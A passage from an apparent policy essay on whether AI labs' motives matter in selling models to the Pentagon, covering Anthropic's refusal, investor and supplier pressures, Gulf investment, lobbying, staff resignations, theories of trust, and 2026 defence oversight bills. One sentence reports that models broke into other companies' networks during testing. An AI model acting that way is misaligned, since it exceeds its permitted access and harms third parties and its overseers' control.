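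Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wants to sound as normal a company as possible. Anthropic also presents slowing down AI development as something for the whole industry to do together. Even a safety-led company would be tempted to write this way, since investors would rather not hear that it plans to give up profits. But if Anthropic does expect to make large sacrifices, understating them to investors is legally risky, so the filing is slight evidence that it expects them to be small. That evidence is weaker still because the filing's cover prominently states that directors must balance profit against other interests.

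### How much the military is worth to each company

Anthropic told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure includes civilian agencies, so the military share is smaller. Government sales could still be substantial, since 1% of revenue would be about $680 million a year if every quarter matched the third quarter's $17 billion.

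For the others, the 2025 award is the best available measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year, so the full $200 million would have been at most 1% of its revenue. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was more than $400 billion, so the same award would have been at most 0.05%. These are upper limits, so the real shares were probably much smaller.

Because military sales make up small shares of revenue, immediate greed is a poor explanation for them. A developer also gives up less revenue by refusing to sell. The small shares don't rule out a longer-term commercial motive, such as wanting a foothold or the government's goodwill.

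xAI's position is different because it belongs to SpaceX. In its own share-offering filing, SpaceX described strong relationships with US agencies as critical to its business. If xAI refused the Pentagon something, SpaceX would have to worry about its rockets and satellites as well as Grok. We should therefore expect xAI to accept demands that Anthropic would refuse, even if the people running both companies felt exactly the same about surveillance.

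Anthropic depends on the companies that supply its computers. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%. Those shares carry no vote on general matters, but suppliers' contracts cover what happens if Anthropic can't pay its rent and when it can draw on promised financing. Zinner points out that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's threatened boycott would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers.

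Anthropic's investors don't seem to have wanted the fight. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* described their lack of support in March 2026. If so, Amodei's refusal was not an attempt to please them, which rules out one commercial explanation. He may still have been trying to please customers and recruits.

Anthropic may find future refusals harder. It has about $70.7 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, due in the year after September 30, 2026, which is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. The company expected to net about $117 billion from selling shares, so it can pay. But commitments this large require rapid growth, and a customer who could slow that growth has more power over Anthropic than the Pentagon had in February. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might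 pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit duties. A fall in the share price after a refusal would put direct pressure on the board.

### What other AI firms said about the Pentagon

We can better judge a lab's decision to sell to militaries if we know how firms without a safety mission make that decision. For his doctoral thesis in law, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, age, location and experience of military work. He then interviewed some of them to find out why they had answered as they did.

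The firms generally considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, but Bowne concluded that contract law and procurement were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. The firms preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work went on, and disliked fixed requirements and rules that don't exist in the commercial market.

The 2025 awards used the flexible kind of agreement that Bowne recommended. If paperwork keeps most firms away from military contracts, a lab that signs is doing what an ordinary firm would do once the paperwork got easier, so signing is even weaker evidence of a special motive, good or bad.

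The thesis is weak evidence that firms care more about cost than ethics. Bowne had participants rate the importance of ethics, their trust in the Pentagon to use AI ethically and their comfort with lethal uses separately from the contract terms, so someone could rate both ethics and terms as very important without showing which they would give up. Bowne was also a military lawyer studying how the military could attract more firms, so people who objected to it on principle may have been less inclined to take part. Participants would also have found it easier to complain to him about paperwork than to tell him that his employer kills people. He finished in February 2023, before the four labs received their 2025 awards and before Anthropic was threatened.

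### Money from governments that aren't democracies

A company that sells to the Pentagon to keep democracies in the lead should be careful about helping autocracies. Investment from autocracies is a good test because the money is tempting and few customers ask where it came from.

Anthropic knowingly failed a strict version of the test. In July 2025, WIRED published a message from Amodei telling staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead Anthropic's next funding round in February 2026, the month of the refusal.

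Amodei distinguished taking Gulf money from giving Gulf states control of the technology. He still opposed putting large data centres in the Gulf, because whoever holds the computers could seize the models. The distinction is reasonable, since a Qatari shareholder gets a share of the profits but no copy of Claude. It is also convenient, because it permits the investment Anthropic needed, and his reasoning began with that need for capital. Amodei told staff in a message that the hope of future investment could give these governments some soft power over the company, and that Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for more. The message is unusually good evidence of how he reasons, because he wrote down the objection to his own decision in it.

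OpenAI also took money from MGX, and it went further in May 2025 by announcing a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi, under a programme it promoted as spreading "democratic AI". The US government supported the project, and OpenAI could argue that the Emirates would otherwise have turned to China. That argument is about American influence, and it would justify working with almost any friendly autocracy.

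Google too has said that democracies should lead in AI, but it has partnered with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund to build an AI centre there. xAI has investors from Qatar, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, but its reasons for selling to the Pentagon were patriotic and it never claimed to be defending democracy in general. All four companies work with autocracies friendly to the United States, which fits loyalty to the United States somewhat better than a principle about democracy.

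### Lobbying for rules that bind

A company that thinks AI is dangerous should want laws that bind both it and its competitors. Lobbying for such laws is much easier than getting them passed.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it poorly fits critics' common suspicion that big companies support regulation to burden small ones. In February 2026, two weeks before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports political candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was likely to irritate the administration, which opposed most state regulation of AI.

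OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. The money is his rather than OpenAI's, but he helps decide what the company does. In 2024, OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, an earlier and tougher Californian bill. Musk, who owns xAI, supported it, which is one of the few pieces of evidence that he would accept limits on his own company for the sake of safety. Anyone who judges xAI only by its military contracts would miss this evidence.

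None of these laws covers what an army does with a model. Amodei has argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI, so we could learn more from whether Anthropic spends money lobbying Congress to close the gap on bulk purchases of Americans' data. A statute would bind every supplier, including those whose models replaced Claude, so a company that mainly wanted to be known as the only careful one would have less reason to pay for the lobbying.

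### Staff as witnesses

Employees see things that outsiders don't, and in 2026 an unusual number of them spoke up. In late February, more than 100 Google employees who work on AI wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff also signed the open letter about the Pentagon's tactics. Dean himself was one of more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees behind the March court brief supporting Anthropic.

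The employees were helping a competitor, and many own shares in the company they work for. People deserve more belief when they speak against their own financial interest. The employees could credibly testify to the danger of the two uses, but they had no inside knowledge of why Anthropic had refused.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on March 7. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than OpenAI gave them. Altman had already admitted that the deal was rushed, and her account from inside the company supports this. The haste counts against OpenAI's claim to be the careful supplier. It is weaker evidence of whether its leaders wanted to prevent harm, since people who want to prevent harm can still be hasty.

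Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned the month before. He wrote at the time that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there. He gave no military example, and he left before the refusal. Two co-founders of xAI also left that month, and their friendly public messages didn't mention military work.

The signature counts are hard to interpret because we don't know what the other employees thought. Google employs more than 180,000 people, and those who didn't sign may have supported the Pentagon, never seen the letter, or depended on a work visa. Signing is also easier for people with rare skills, who can find another job within days.

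Shares affect what staff are willing to say. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave when the board fired Altman in 2023. Many believed in him, but they were also about to sell shares at a price that his departure put in doubt. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the policy after Vox exposed it. Praise or silence from former employees before that date is therefore very weak evidence about the company.

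Anthropic's employees now vote on one of the Trust's directors, and many became rich when the company went public. If they ever vote on a director who wants to give up a large contract, their savings will be at stake. Their support for the February refusal is more credible because it put the value of their shares at risk.

The engineers with security clearances know the most about military use. They may have seen an officer's prompts and the model's outputs, but they could go to prison for describing them.

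## Whether motive matters when limits can be checked

A company's motive would matter less if outsiders could check what the military did with its models, just as a shopper who counts her change doesn't need to know why Kant's shopkeeper is honest. Some critics go further and think that judging a supplier's motive is the wrong approach, because society should not depend on it.

### Mill on the act and the agent

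The philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* that a motive has no bearing on whether an action is right, although it has a great deal to do with "the worth of the agent". In his view, someone who saves a drowning stranger does the right thing even if they hope for a reward.

The clergyman J. Llewelyn Davies objected that a tyrant might pull an enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in intention as well as motive, because his rescue is only the first step of an act far worse than letting the man drown.

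Suppose two labs accept the same ban on surveillance, one from conscience and the other to please its engineers. If both enforce it equally well, Mill would judge their conduct equally good. A lab that accepts the ban but plans to drop it once the army depends on its model is more like Mill's tyrant, who saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him, because it intends something different from the other two labs.

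Mill also thought a motive matters a great deal to our opinion of a person when it reveals "a bent of character" that is likely to produce useful or harmful actions. So even on his view, motive can help us predict what a company will do. How much we need that prediction depends on how well others can control the company and its customer.

### Rules that don't rely on a supplier's conscience

In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, argues that companies tried to set limits through usage policies because the government had no clear framework of its own. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is an internal policy, and it largely leaves out software that only suggests targets to a person. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hurriedly and in private, without oversight from Congress. A contract with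 a company with perfect motives would still have most of these faults, and it would cover only that company's models.

Khlaaf's objection is about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. A lab may know better than anyone how often its model makes mistakes, but that knowledge doesn't determine how many mistakes a country should tolerate in a system that helps choose targets. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) point out that the first Cold War risk analyses of nuclear systems established limits that society accepted and that engineers still apply to defence systems. Governments have yet to agree on such limits for AI, and Khlaaf and West think that doing so requires democratic deliberation. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when labs make these life-or-death decisions instead.

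Khlaaf's argument applies to sincere companies too. A safety motive might make a lab's forecasts more honest, but it doesn't give the lab authority to decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone else, and it doesn't make the lab competent. Khlaaf noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the labs for failing to get their voluntary promises written into law. He told Axios that all of them "succumb to the incentives" (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). If he is right, changing the incentives is better than looking for the most virtuous lab.

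### Why outsiders may still need to judge motives

The main reply is that no set of rules covers everything. Contracts leave gaps, sometimes on purpose. Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* says that labs keep their usage policies vague and change them often, which leaves their leaders free to decide later. Secrecy hides many uses even from the supplier. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The rules also lag behind the technology. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the official definition of an autonomous weapon needs updating to include the software that selects targets.

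Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance helps describe how people depend on others whom they can't fully check. Kant's neighbours supposedly relied on his daily walk to tell the time. If he had overslept one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he didn't walk for their benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. Baier's *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) describes trust as roughly "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

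If inspectors could see every military use of a model, the public could rely on the lab without having to trust it, and the lab's motive would matter little. Where nobody can inspect, the public has to accept some vulnerability whether or not it trusts the lab.

Russell Hardin had a less demanding idea of trust, which he called "encapsulated interest". In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust reproduces, he says that I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and so have a reason to take my interests seriously. A purely commercial lab could be trustworthy in this sense. But the relationship it wants to continue is with the Pentagon, so under Hardin's theory, somebody whose phone records a general is searching, and who may not even be a customer, has less reason to trust the lab than the general does.

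Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002) that people should aim to trust only those who deserve it, rather than to trust more, and that they need evidence they can assess to do this. In later talks she broke trustworthiness down into competence, honesty and reliability at a particular task. Asking only about a lab's motives leaves out competence, because a lab can be honest about wanting to prevent surveillance and still be bad at noticing it.

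### A use that nobody wrote a rule for

Suppose the Pentagon wants to use a model to combine phone locations, messages and camera footage into a file on every adult in a foreign city, most of whom it has no reason to suspect of anything. Suppose also that US law allows this and the contract doesn't mention it. Such a contract is realistic, since Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

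An inspector who discovered the programme would have no rule to enforce, but the supplier could still object, so its motive might matter. A company that mainly wants revenue would probably supply the model unless it feared publicity, and a company loyal to the government would supply it gladly.

A safety-led company is harder to predict. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance of Americans on democratic grounds, which seem to apply equally to people in other democracies. But it has allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis since 2024. To predict whether it would allow mass surveillance in those countries, we would need to know whose freedom it wants to protect, and we can't infer that from its safety motive alone.

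Some invented numbers show how much the motive might matter. Suppose a safety-led company that learned of the programme would object with probability 0.5 and a commercial one with probability 0.1, and we are 70% sure that the supplier is safety-led. The probability that it would object if it knew is

$$0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.1=0.38.$$

If the supplier has only a 30% chance of finding out, the probability of an objection falls to about 11%. If we became certain that the supplier was safety-led, that would rise only to 15%. Giving its cleared staff a 90% chance of seeing the programme would raise the probability from 11% to 34%, even if we learned nothing more about the motive. But if we knew the supplier was commercial, the same access would bring the probability only to 9%. Access and a safety motive together therefore raise the probability much more than either does alone.

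For cases like this one, the reply shows that motive helps predict what a company will do about a use nobody foresaw, but only if the company finds out about the use and is free to object.

### Whether a good company should have a veto

Some critics would not want the company to be free to object. America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* complains that Anthropic's prohibitions were so vague that they could give a private company more authority over the Pentagon. A good motive doesn't answer this complaint, because voters can't remove Amodei however well he means. An elected government may find a company acting on conscience harder to deal with than a greedy one, because the greedy one would drop its objections for enough money.

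The usual answer is that any supplier may decline to sell. Wildeford writes in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that in normal contracting, a customer whose requirements change ends the contract rather than coercing the supplier. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* accepts that the government should decide which lawful military uses to pursue, but says the government may not retaliate against a company that refuses the deal. It adds that removing a supplier's limits doesn't by itself make the government more capable.

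This answer is convincing when the customer can buy elsewhere. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified systems to other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not act as a veto. It would have come much closer to being a veto if no other lab had a comparable model, or if all the labs had insisted on the same limits. The objection is also stronger against a supplier that can switch off a model during an operation than against one that states its limits before the sale.

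In June 2026, President Trump issued *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11), a memorandum that requires agencies to make sure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

It is unclear whether the memorandum rules out limits that exist only in a contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, interprets it as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording concerns the ability to stop a system from working, and Anthropic's contractual limits did not give the company that ability. If the law firm is right, a careful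 lab will have to choose between selling without limits and not selling. The public would then depend almost entirely on the government's own rules.

### The checks that exist and the bills of 2026

Congress makes many of those rules in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill it passes every year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version for fiscal year 2027, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a common text. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) compares the two versions with several separate Senate bills, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the checks that Congress had already created.

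| Check | What already exists | What the 2026 proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in law | Few specific to AI; the directive on autonomous weapons is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive | The Senate committee's version bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, some domestic surveillance, and autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment |
| Independent testing | A Pentagon testing office; assessments of widely used AI models, due by January 2028 | Tests in realistic conditions, and reviews before the military uses a system |
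| Cleared inspectors | The Pentagon's inspector general, with general powers to investigate | Incident records and targeting logs to inspect, but no dedicated inspectorate |
| Reports to Congress | Notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives its directive; yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029 | Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill requires notice of certain high-consequence capabilities |
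| Whistleblowing | Protection for contractors' staff who report lawbreaking or serious dangers to the authorities | Senator Adam Schiff's bill adds protections for whistleblowers on military AI |

The limits in the Senate committee's version resemble those in Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act. Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances, but Just Security reports that the committee dropped this exception. Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the directive's existing waiver would survive. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's text is less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

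The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive, which NSPM-11 had already required it to do by early September. A separate bipartisan House bill would put human oversight of AI weapons into law, according to Axios's *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

Most of these proposals depend on human judgment, but none specifies how much time a person needs to exercise it. The Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn declaration that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many officers were presumably working at once, so we can't tell how long anyone spent on each target. The Senate committee's text would not require the Pentagon to disclose this.

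Testing could catch some bad systems before they reach an officer. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Maven would have failed the standard in Slotkin's bill, which would allow a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if it made no more errors than a trained person.

But the Pentagon has been weakening the office that would do this work. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025, in remarks reprinted by the AI Now Institute, that the Pentagon had cut the office in half. Liang reports that the latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The assessments due in 2028 also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so they would exclude a targeting tool used by forty analysts, no matter how dangerous its mistakes were.

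The requirements for reporting to Congress are also narrow. The Pentagon must report when it waives its rules for an autonomous weapon, but not when an officer approves a target that a chatbot suggested. Gillibrand's bill covers more, listing intelligence support for lethal targeting and "homeland-facing surveillance" among the uses that the defence secretary could designate as high-consequence (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Compiling files on everyone in a foreign city would not clearly fit either category, so Congress might hear about it only if the secretary chose to include it.

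Whistleblowers could reveal uses that nobody had to report. According to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*, Schiff's bill would also require detailed records of how the military selected its targets. Investigators could check a whistleblower's account against those records. But the surveillance of the foreign city broke neither the law nor the contract, so existing protections might not apply to an engineer who reported it. The engineer could do little except tell the company and hope that it cared.
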